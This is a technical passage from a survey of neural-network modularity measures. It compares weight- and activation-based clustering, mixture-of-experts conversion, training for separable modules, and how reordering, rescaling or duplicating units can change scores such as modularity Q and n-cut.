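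### Clusters from weights and clusters from activations

Hod and colleagues clustered the same image classifiers using two kinds of edges, weights and squared Spearman correlations between activations. They clustered with each kind across the whole network and layer by layer, using 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer and tested each piece.

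They compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using four tests:

- Accuracy drop is the fall in accuracy when they remove the group.
- Class range is the difference between the class that loses the most accuracy and the class that loses the least. A large range suggests that the group serves particular classes.
- Visualization score is the total size of the units' values before the ReLU on an image generated to make that total as large as possible. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features.
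- Output entropy is how undecided the network is about the class of that image. Low entropy links the group to a class.

To summarize a test, they ranked each piece against its random counterparts, turned the ranks into percentiles, and averaged the negative logarithms of the percentiles to get the Fisher statistic. It is 0.98 if the clusters are no better than random groups and about 3.7 if every piece beats all 19 of its random counterparts. The best pieces have a large effect on the average, so if half of the pieces beat every random group and the other half lost to every one, the statistic would still be 1.86. A high value means that some pieces stand out, but the typical one may not.

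The table shows the results for clusters found in the whole network at once. Dashes mark tests that were not reported.

| Network | Accuracy drop, weights | Accuracy drop, activations | Visualization, weights | Visualization, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
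| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | – | – |

Neither weight-based nor activation-based edges did better overall. Including the layer-by-layer results, weights did better in six of ten comparisons on accuracy drop, and activations did better in six of ten on visualization. Hod and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the weight-based method uses no data from running the network.

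Individual networks can still show large differences between weights and activations. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the visualization statistic was 1.46 for weights and 2.34 for activations. The gap widened when each layer was clustered separately, with 1.00 for weights and 2.67 for activations. The order reversed on class range, with 2.12 for weights and 0.97 for activations.

The visualization test probably favours activation-based clusters. A group scores well if its units can all have large pre-ReLU values on the same image, and the activation-based method groups units whose pre-ReLU values vary together. Success on this test is therefore weaker evidence for activation-based clusters than for weight-based ones.

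The class-range result for weights also needs care. Hod and colleagues' effect measure runs from 0 to 2 and equals 1 when clusters match random groups on average. It was only 0.41 for class range, so a few weight-based clusters were unusually important for particular classes, while most were much less class-specific than random groups.

### How different clusters can pass the same test

The two methods could have found different clusters despite their similar test results. In the earlier example of a layer with 64 units, half of the units receive x1 and half receive x2, and each half sends half of its output to y1 and half to y2. Suppose that in every example one input is 1 and the other is 0, and that each input is 1 in half of the examples. The table shows the results of three tests, modelled on those above, for clusters of 32 units.

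| Test | Grouped by input | Grouped by output | Evenly mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error after removal, both outputs together | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Difference in that error between the outputs | 0 | 256 | 0 |
| Highest total activation on any example | 32 | 16 | 16 |

Removing a cluster grouped by input or by output does twice as much damage as removing a mixed group, so both partitions pass the first test equally well. In the other two tests, only the clusters grouped by output matter more for one output than the other, and only the clusters grouped by input become fully active on a single example.

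The VGG results show a similar pattern: activation-based clusters do better on visualization, and weight-based clusters do better on class range. This kind of difference would make sense, because activation correlations depend on upstream connections, while the weight graph also includes outgoing ones. But Hod and colleagues do not report how much the two partitions overlap, so their results cannot confirm this.

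They also tested a task with a known division, training fully connected networks on the same side-by-side digit sums that Filan and colleagues had used. They clustered the units of the first hidden layer and plotted how each cluster's units correlated with each pixel. Whether the clustering used weights or activations, nearly all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups. This is evidence that the clusters match the halves, which the n-cut for the same task could not provide. It applies only to the first layer, where the separation is easiest because the digits have not yet been combined.

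Redundant units could explain some of these successes. If a cluster contains every copy of a useful unit, removing it destroys the information that unit carries, while removing a random group usually leaves a copy behind. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the whole explanation, because activation-based clustering should be better at finding copies, but its clusters were not reliably more important. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies.

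| VGG on CIFAR-10, accuracy drop | With regularization | Without regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Activations, whole network | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Activations, layer by layer | 1.56 | 1.76 |

The activation-based results rose slightly, which supports their argument. The weight-based results fell, in one case below the level of random groups, so redundancy may well have contributed to them.

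These tests show that weights alone can identify some groups of units that matter to the network. They don't show that the groups work independently. A group can be essential because the rest of the network relies on it, which is the opposite of modularity.

### Splitting a language model into experts

A more practical test is whether a network still works when it uses only some of its clusters. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to save computation by converting language models into mixtures of experts, which are networks that run only a few groups of units, the experts, for each input.

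One of their models, T5-Large, has 700 million parameters and 4,096 ReLU units in each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. They split each of these layers into 128 groups of 32 units in three ways:

- The weight-based split puts units with similar incoming weights together.
- The co-activation split uses a graph. The edge between two units is the product of their activations, added up over the training examples, and an algorithm divides the graph into equal groups with strong internal connections.
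- The random split is the control.

The model then used only 20% of the groups for each input. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of selecting these groups. The best practical one was a small network trained to predict how active each group would be. As a near-ideal comparison, they also selected groups by their actual total activation, which requires computing every unit first. A much cruder method represented each group by the incoming weights of one randomly chosen unit. The table gives accuracy in percent on classifying single sentences (SST-2), classifying pairs of sentences (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE).

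| Selection method | Split | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all units used | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Trained predictor | Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Trained predictor | Weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Trained predictor | Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Real activation | Random | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Real activation | Weights | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Real activation | Co-activation | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
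| One random unit | Random | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| One random unit | Weights | 70.6 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| One random unit | Co-activation | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With the trained predictor, the weight-based and co-activation splits are nearly tied, and both beat the random split by 1.3 to 4.0 points. Zhang and colleagues rate co-activation best overall, but with their best predictor the two splits differ by at most half a point, and each is sometimes ahead.

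The two splits differ much more under the cruder selection method. On MNLI, co-activation groups reached 68.5%, while weight-based groups reached 36.4%, about the same as random groups. This may be because the co-activation graph gives very active units large edges and so tends to group them together, which would make the important groups easier to find. So whether the two measures look equally good depends on how the model uses their groups.

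The near-tie also arises because both splits reflect the units' inputs. A unit's incoming weights largely determine when it is active. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about clusters based on outgoing weights or on units' effects on the output.

High accuracy with 20% of the units is not strong evidence of modules either. When Zhang and colleagues selected groups by their real activation, even randomly formed groups came within 2.2 points of the full model. For 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of the units in T5-Large are active, so any reasonable choice of groups can include most of the active units.

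When two methods are almost equally good at saving computation, the one that needs no data is preferable. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) keeps the weight-based split and adapts it to the gated layers of newer language models. In these layers, one set of weights controls how much of another set's output passes through, and the paper clusters units by the controlling weights.

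### How sparse do connections between modules have to be?

The tests so far look for modules in a trained network. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead set the wiring in advance, building recurrent networks from two modules of 25 units each. Within a module, every unit connects to every other, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules exists. Earlier authors cited this experiment both for and against the idea that sparse connections produce specialization.

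In the main version, each module sees one handwritten digit and has its own output. The digit the network must report depends on whether the two digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules could therefore divide the work almost completely, with each identifying its own digit and sending the other only a single bit for its parity.

With this wiring, Q depends only on p:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

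The table gives some values calculated from the formula.

| Connections in each direction | p | Q | Share of all connections that cross between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 | 0.2% |

To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman checked how strongly each module was linked to each digit. They did this in three ways:

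- Probing means training a new network to identify a digit from one module's activations.
- Ablation means removing a module's activations and measuring how much worse a new network, trained on both modules, becomes at identifying each digit.
- The correlation measure compares a module's activations for pairs of examples that share one digit but not the other.

They scaled each result so that chance is 0 and a perfect link is 1, then took the difference between the scaled results for the two digits. Suppose probing identifies a module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Chance is 10%, so the scaled values are 0.94 and 0.5, and the module's specialization is 0.44. If the other module has the same accuracies with the digits swapped, the network also scores 0.44.

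All three measures showed that specialization was weak even with Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Even when 90% of a network's connections stay inside its two modules, each module can therefore hold a good deal of information about both digits. Separation was far weaker in the ImageNet networks of Filan and colleagues, although more connections inevitably cross between clusters when a network is divided into 12 instead of two.

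An earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, gives more exact thresholds. It used modules of 100 units and a somewhat different set of measures. Two of these began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections present. The third, which locates the most useful weights for each digit, rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4.

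The thresholds are probably this strict because each connection transmits a continuous number at every time step, which can carry much more than one bit. A few connections may therefore be enough to reveal which digit the other module received.

This is also a problem for Q. In the published study, the number of connections between modules was the main influence on specialization when each module had its own input, but Q depends on the fraction. With a hundred connections in each direction, Q is 0.49 for modules of 100 units and only 0.36 for modules of 25 units.

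The design causes part of the rise near the maximum, because a module that receives one digit and has no connection to the other module cannot identify the other digit, however the network is trained. In a harder test, where both modules receive both digits, Béna and Goodman found less specialization. It depended mainly on module size, appearing when a module had too few units to identify both digits alone.

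Specialization also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, modules did not specialize, since knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Specialization was stronger when the inputs were letters and the two modules received letters from different sets. So networks with the same wiring can differ in how separately their modules function, depending on what they have to learn.

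Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single example. In networks with many connections between modules, it fell as soon as the modules started to communicate. If the inputs were noisy, it kept falling as the modules exchanged more information. Q cannot measure these changes when it is calculated from fixed connections.

The experiment gives good evidence that moderately separate wiring is not enough to produce separate function, at least in small networks. It does not show that Q is useless in general, since this version of Q counts connections but ignores the sizes of their weights. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that it may not be the best measure of structure.

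### Training a network to have separate wiring

Golechha and colleagues did take the sizes of weights into account. Their score, clusterability (C), is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. With k equal clusters and no structure, C is about 1/k. In each layer of the two-track network, it is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Because the weights are squared, a strong connection between clusters counts for more than several weak ones.

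Clustering by weights and clustering by gradients both gave a C of only about 0.6 for two clusters on CIFAR-10. To get that value in the two-track network, the cross-track weights would have to be 0.82, compared with 1 within the tracks. Neither method revealed modules that the other had missed, although both used the same clustering algorithm and C was calculated from the weights in both cases. C would therefore be low for a network whose modules work separately despite strong connections between them.

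They then trained networks to be separate, using the loss

loss = prediction error − λC,

with C added up over the layers they wanted to divide. A larger λ puts more emphasis on separation. They give its value as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but report that the results were stable across different values.

They divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units instead of using the clusters that either method had found, because gradient-based clusters gave training only a slightly better start and the advantage disappeared. Networks were flexible enough to adapt to these arbitrary divisions. The table shows C for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two rounds of further training.

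| Number of clusters | C expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With two clusters, the final value corresponds to cross-track weights of only 0.13. The original model had no detectable separation with four or eight clusters.

Golechha and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), and the language models GPT-2 small and Gemma. The transformer solved its task with every part fully separated. However, its representation of the numbers looked very similar to one already found in an ordinary transformer, so it had probably learned the same algorithm with more cleanly separated connections.

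On CIFAR-10, separation did reduce the number of parameters a network needed to recognize a given class. To find the circuit for each class, the researchers repeatedly deleted connections that the network did not need to recognize it. These circuits had on average 61% more parameters in ordinary networks than in separated ones. The loss removes connections between clusters, but that alone does not explain the difference, because by the researchers' count those connections make up only 0.37% of the network's parameters. However, circuits for different classes can still share units, so smaller circuits are not necessarily separate.

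Evidence that the clusters specialized is weaker. An early version of the study reported that individual clusters specialized in particular classes. One cluster, for example, was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. The revised version compares such results with ordinary networks and concludes that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability. This control is important because an arbitrary block of units in an ordinary network can also happen to matter more for some classes than others.

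The results for language models were also discouraging. For about 80% of the samples, no module in the separated GPT-2 could predict correctly when it was the only one active in its layer. The ordinary model did better. Gemma, trained on chemistry questions with the separation loss, showed no specialization by topic and performed worse than without the loss.

Modules with separate weights in one layer can still depend on each other in later layers. Suppose the two-track network has no cross-track weights in its first layer but keeps them in its second. C is then 1 for the first layer, and h1 and h2 each respond to a single input. But y1 is still h1 + 0.5 h2, so neither unit can produce it alone. When only some of a language model's layers are divided, modules can combine their results in many other places.

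### Separate function without separate wiring

A later study suggests that the two can also disagree in the other direction. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared the separation loss with a method that puts no constraint on weights. They divided a layer of 512 units into four modules that compete for each image, with only the most active module staying on. The loss rewards a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules overall. The part of the loss that governs the competition does not use class labels.

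They then measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. With four modules, this cannot exceed 1.39 nats (2 bits). The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training | Accuracy | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Separation loss | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

By this measure, separate wiring produced almost no functional separation, while competition produced a good deal. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, also tended to share a module. The comparison favours competition, because its loss encourages the identity of the winning module to carry information about the image. But the loss does not require that information to be about the class, so the result does not simply follow from the training goal.

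In networks with two divided layers, Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each module and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes (those for which it was usually the most active module) with the loss on all other classes. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

| Training | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Separation loss | 21.9 | 13.9 |
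| Competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Here the separation loss does much better, producing twice as large a difference as competition in the earlier layer, where competition was barely ahead of ordinary training. But its modules divided the classes very unevenly. One module handled 69 of the 100 classes in the earlier layer and 86 in the later one, while with competition each module handled between 23 and 28. These results come from one training run per method, so the exact differences may not be reliable. Still, they make it hard to conclude that separate wiring has no effect on function. The answer depends on whether function is defined by which module is most active or by which module the network needs.

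## Can relabelling or rescaling units change the score?

Many different sets of weights make a network give the same output for every input. Switching between these sets is a function-preserving change. If such a change alters a modularity score, the score partly reflects an arbitrary choice of weights rather than what the network computes.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes different types of unit allow without altering the network's output. ReLU units can be reordered, and a unit's activation can be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Sigmoid units and GELU units (a smooth relative of the ReLU) can only be reordered. These changes work for any weights, but particular networks can allow others, as Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick point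 out in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For example, if a ReLU unit never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value.

### Reordering units

Swapping h1 and h2 in the two-track network doesn't change the outputs if each unit keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. *Swap and Scale*, a short post about these changes, explains that a layer of N units has N! possible orders. For 64 units, that is more than 10^89.

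Reordering the units changes neither Q nor the n-cut, because both formulas add up edge weights inside and between clusters and don't use a unit's position in the layer. The tracks have a Q of 0.167 and an n-cut of 0.667 in any order. A search that uses random steps might return a different partition after a reordering, but it might also do so if run twice on the same network.

Reordering units is different from shuffling weights, which Filan and colleagues do to get a baseline. Shuffling moves individual weights, so it changes the function. For example, swapping only the two weights entering h1 makes h1 and h2 both compute 0.5 x1 + x2. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the outputs become 0.75 and 0.75 instead of 1.25 and 1. The swap also lowers Q for the tracks to 0.080.

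### Where order does matter

Reordering units can change a score that depends on their positions. If researchers decide in advance that the first unit of every layer belongs to one cluster and the second to the other, swapping h1 and h2 lowers Q from 0.167 to −0.167. Golechha and colleagues defined their clusters as blocks of neighbouring units. They found no detectable separation into four or eight clusters in Pythia-70m before further training, but this result applies only to those blocks. The model could have had modules whose units were scattered across them.

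Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, use position deliberately. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a location and adds a wiring cost to the loss. The cost of a connection is its length multiplied by its absolute weight. Suppose the tracks are a distance of 1 apart, the layers are also 1 apart, and length is horizontal plus vertical distance. Connections within a track then have length 1 and connections across tracks have length 2, so the wiring cost of the two-track network is

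4 × 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 8

Swapping h1 and h2 makes the strong weights run diagonally and changes the cost to 10, but the function, Q and n-cut stay the same. During training, the method regularly searches for swaps that lower the cost, because gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections.

When one output depended on two of four inputs and the other output on the remaining two, the trained network split into two separate parts. Liu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because neither their loss nor the usual penalties depend on the order of the units. Parts that look separate do not always work independently. A network trained on addition modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, but removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting.

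Unit order also matters when comparing or combining separately trained networks, because the third unit of one has no particular relation to the third unit of another. Averaging the two-track network's weights with those of its swapped copy makes every weight 0.75. Both outputs are then 1.125 (x1 + x2), and Q for the tracks is 0, compared with 0.167 for each of the original networks.

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) studied how much the error rises along a straight line between two networks' weights, and how much of that rise disappears when one network's units are reordered. They found that a single reordering, chosen after training, also worked for earlier stages of training and for successively pruned versions of the networks. Researchers need to match two networks' units in this way before they can tell whether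 the networks contain the same modules.

The units of two networks are unlikely to match exactly, even after reordering and rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of the units. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, but a more flexible linear connection did significantly better. The two networks' units were therefore similar, but not reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

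### Rescaling units

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c also multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. *Swap and Scale* allows c to be any non-zero number, but it has to be positive for ReLU units. If c is −1, an incoming sum of 2 becomes −2, and the ReLU then outputs 0 instead of −2.

In the two-track network, let c be 4 for h1 and 1/4 for h2.

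| Connection | Original weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 4 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x1 to h2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| h1 to y1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| h1 to y2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| h2 to y1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| h2 to y2 | 1 | 4 |

For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 is now 4 and h2 is 0.125, but y1 is still 1.25 and y2 is still 1. The scores depend on the partition.

| Partition | Q, original | Q, rescaled | n-cut, original | n-cut, rescaled |
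|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two tracks | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| {x1, x2, h1} and {h2, y1, y2} | 0 | 0.441 | 1 | 0.118 |

The second partition now has the highest Q of all 203, so a perfect search would choose it over the tracks. But it doesn't describe any division of labour. It groups h1 with the inputs because h1's incoming weights are large, and h2 with the outputs because h2's outgoing weights are large.

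For a general c, with h2 scaled by 1/c, the second partition's score is

Q = c² / (c² + 1) − 0.5

It beats the tracks once c exceeds √2 (about 1.41), and it approaches 0.5 as c grows. Almost any ReLU network with one hidden layer can get close to 0.5 in the same way. The method is to scale some hidden units up and the others down, group the first set with the inputs and the second with the outputs, and choose the factors so that the two clusters have equal weight. All the connections between the clusters then become negligible.

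The tracks' score stays the same here only because the two factors balance. Scaling h1 alone by 10 lowers their Q to 0.067, and scaling by 100 lowers Q to −0.038.

Comparing the network with shuffled copies does not solve the problem. A network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 64 outputs in which every weight is 1 has no structure, and shuffling leaves it unchanged. Scaling half of the hidden units by 4 and the other half by 1/4 does not change what the network computes, but it gives a Q of 0.441 for the same kind of partition. The rescaled network's shuffled copies have no such division, because shuffling scatters the strong weights over all the units, so the network would look modular relative to its copies.

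Rescaling also changes which weights pruning removes. Removing the four smallest weights from the original two-track network leaves two separate tracks. In the rescaled version, the four smallest are all the weights into h2 and all the weights out of h1, so removing them cuts every path from the inputs to the outputs. Watanabe and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would also remove these four, although it keeps every connection in the original network.

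This problem largely does not affect language models that use GELU units in simple feed-forward layers, because GELU units do not allow rescaling. It does affect the gated layers of newer models, because the values that the gate multiplies are plain weighted sums. Multiplying the incoming weights of one of these sums by any non-zero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

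### Which edges change?

Rescaling affects other graphs differently when each hidden unit i's activations are multiplied by their own positive factor cᵢ and the network's inputs and outputs stay the same. A weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer is multiplied by cⱼ/cᵢ, because unit i's activations are cᵢ times as large and unit j's must be cⱼ times as large. Covariance is multiplied by cᵢcⱼ, because it multiplies the two units' activations. Output sensitivity measures the effect of a fixed change in activation. If a unit's activations are four times as large, a change of 1 has a quarter of the effect, so output sensitivity for the pair is divided by cᵢcⱼ.

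| Edge between units i and j | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|
| Size of the weight from i to j | Multiplied by cⱼ / cᵢ |
| Derivative of j with respect to i | Multiplied by cⱼ / cᵢ |
| Integrated gradient from i to j | Multiplied by cⱼ |
| Weight times activation, from i to j | Multiplied by cⱼ |
| Covariance, input sensitivity | Multiplied by cᵢcⱼ |
| Output sensitivity, Hessian similarity | Divided by cᵢcⱼ |
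| Pearson and Spearman correlation, mutual information | Unchanged |
| Normalized versions of the four similarity measures | Unchanged |

Rescaling units can change the score substantially when similarity is unnormalized. Suppose a layer contains two pairs of units. Each unit has variance 1, and the covariance is 0.8 within a pair and 0.2 across pairs. Q for the pairs is 0.167. Scaling one unit of each pair by 10 raises the covariance between those two units to 20, the largest in the layer, and Q falls to −0.102. If the edges are correlations, Q stays at 0.167. If the original numbers were output sensitivities, Q would also fall to −0.102, but because the two units that were not rescaled would have the strongest edge.

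Integrated gradients are only partly protected from rescaling, because multiplying the derivative by the source's activation cancels the source's factor but not the target's. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, the rescaling by 4 and 1/4 lowers Q for the tracks from 0.167 to 0.107 and raises Q for the other partition from −0.005 to 0.199, so the ranking reverses, as it did with weights.

Rescaling units doesn't change normalized similarities, because they divide by each unit's similarity to itself, which contains the same scale factors. Lange and colleagues add a small safeguard against dividing by zero, so an extreme rescaling could still affect the result. The cosine between two units' outgoing weights cancels the scales of those two units, but rescaling a unit in the next layer multiplies one component of both weight vectors and can change the angle between them.

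Lange and colleagues were not sure that normalized measures should always be used, even if they are immune to rescaling. They cited an argument that covariance is more meaningful than correlation, because the directions in which activations vary most affect learning and match differences that people perceive. In a ReLU network, though, a unit's variance is little guide to its effect on the next layer unless its outgoing weights are also known. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged.

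Reversing signs can also change some scores. A tanh unit gives the opposite output for the opposite input, so reversing the signs of its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights preserves the network's function. The absolute weights don't change, but the signed, directed version of Q described earlier does. If the two-track network used tanh units, reversing these signs for h1 would lower that score for the tracks from 0.167 to 0.

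### Fixing the scale

Rescaling becomes a practical problem when researchers train a network to improve its score. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are low when a graph is easy to divide, so Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, adds three of them to the loss as a penalty. A network could reduce this penalty by rescaling its units, but he writes that such changes "do not make the network any more modular in any real sense".

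His solution is to rescale every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias together have an L2 norm of √2. It works through the layers from input to output, dividing each unit's outgoing weights by the factor that multiplied its incoming ones. Any excess scale ends up in the last layer of weights. The √2 comes from He initialization, a standard way to choose starting weights. This method gives the weights entering a unit with n inputs a variance of 2/n, so their squares add up to about 2.

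The two versions of the two-track network become identical under this rule. The weights into each hidden unit are 1.26 and 0.63, and those out of it are 0.79 and 0.40. Q is again 0.167 for the tracks, and −0.007 for the partition that had scored higher after rescaling.

Filan tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows averages over ten networks.

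| Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan concludes that the penalty makes networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies. The increase relative to shuffled copies holds only after pruning, when accuracy was also almost four points lower with the penalty than without it. He describes the normalization only as part of training with the penalty. If the networks trained without the penalty kept their original scales, the normalization could account for some of the difference in n-cuts.

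Golechha and colleagues' separation loss, which rewards a high share of squared weight inside clusters (C), seems open to the same problem. Suppose x1 and h1 form one cluster, and x2 and h2 form another. If h1 receives only x1, while h2 receives both inputs, all with weights of 1, C is 0.667 in the first layer. Dividing h2's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises C to 0.990. C in the second layer stays at 1 if each hidden unit sends its output only to its own cluster. The loss would therefore improve, although h2 still depends on both inputs as much as before.

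Normalizations other than fixing the incoming norm can favour different partitions. Suppose h2's outgoing weights in the two-track network are multiplied by nine, to 4.5 and 9, which makes h2 more influential than h1. The table shows Q for three partitions of this network under three normalizations, all of which preserve its function.

| Rule for each hidden unit | Tracks | h1 with inputs, h2 with outputs | h2 with inputs, h1 with outputs |
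|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm is √2 | 0.085 | 0.146 | −0.304 |
| Outgoing norm is √2 | 0.085 | −0.304 | 0.146 |
| Incoming and outgoing norms are equal | 0.111 | −0.031 | −0.031 |

A different one of the three partitions scores best under each rule. The scores also depend on the constant used. With an incoming norm of 1 instead of √2, the first two scores in the top row would be 0.061 and 0.095. Normalization makes scores repeatable, but researchers still have to justify their choice of rule.

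*Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) discusses the same problem for measures of a network's overall size and considers two remedies. The first is to take the lowest value among all rescaled versions of the network, and the second is to multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, because rescaling doesn't change these products. In the two-track network, the product along the path from x1 through h1 to y1 is 1 both before rescaling (1 × 1) and after (4 × 0.25). The path sums that Patil and colleagues use to connect inputs with outputs are unaffected for the same reason, but they don't provide edges for the hidden units. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* takes a third approach, which is to design models that read other networks' weights and handle rescaling correctly.

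### Does training settle the scale?

One reply is that nobody rescales a network's weights by arbitrary factors after training. If training tends to produce particular scales, the trained weights may be a reasonable basis for a score.

Weight decay, which is essentially an L2 penalty on the weights, does favour particular scales. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have norm a and its outgoing weights have norm b. After rescaling by c, their contribution to the penalty is

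c²a² + b²/c²

The sum of squared weights is smallest when the norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal. In the two-track network, this sum is 5 originally and 40.2 after rescaling by 4 and 1/4, so weight decay would strongly favour the original.

*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the neural balance theorem and proves it with the same rescaling argument. *PathProx* (2022) states that the norms must be equal at any minimum of the loss with weight decay. According to *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), researchers have also observed the balance in practice.

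This is a good argument against treating extreme rescalings as typical, but many of the networks in Filan and colleagues' experiments were trained without weight decay, and training may not reach the minimum the theorem describes. The balance also depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty equalizes the sums of the absolute weights instead of the L2 norms, which can give different scales and a different Q.

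Without any penalty, the starting weights have a lasting influence. Rescaling a unit does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. If training took infinitely small steps, the difference between a unit's squared incoming and outgoing norms would therefore never change. Real training takes larger steps, so the difference is only approximately constant. He initialization makes the two norms about equal between layers of the same width, but makes the outgoing norm smaller before a small output layer. With 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, a unit in the last hidden layer starts with an incoming norm of about 1.41 and an outgoing norm of about 0.28.

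Besides balancing scales, weight decay drives the weights of many units to zero, as *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* explains. Once the norms are equal, a unit's contribution to the penalty is 2ab, which is proportional to its overall strength, so weight decay acts like an L1 penalty. This may help explain why some of Filan and colleagues' L2-regularized networks had small, nearly disconnected groups of units.

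Uneven scales may be only a modest problem in practice. The best evidence is from Lange and colleagues, who found that normalization usually changed their clusters little, except for downstream clusters under strong L1 or L2 regularization. They did not test weight-based graphs.

A similar dispute concerns flat minima, sets of weights around which the loss rises only slowly. Some researchers had argued that networks at flat minima make fewer errors on new data. Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected that rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In the two-track network, scaling h1 by 4 multiplies the curvature of the loss by 16 with respect to h1's outgoing weights and divides it by 16 with respect to its incoming ones. In response, later researchers defined measures of flatness that rescaling does not affect. Raw sharpness is therefore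 not a property of the function, but this doesn't rule out a useful correlation among networks trained in the usual way. The same is true of Q calculated from raw weights.

### Splitting a unit into copies

A network can also gain units without changing its outputs. For example, two units can replace h1 if each has the same incoming weights and bias as h1, and outgoing weights half as large. The copies always have the same activation, so they correlate perfectly. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn more generally that parameters that play no part in a network's computation can obscure its internal structure.

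Splitting units into copies can create modules in an activation-based graph. Suppose the cross-track weights are 0.2, so that h1 and h2 correlate at 0.385. The table shows the highest Q for the hidden layer when both units are split into the same number of copies.

| Copies of each hidden unit | Highest Q from correlations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.161 |
| 16 | 0.209 |

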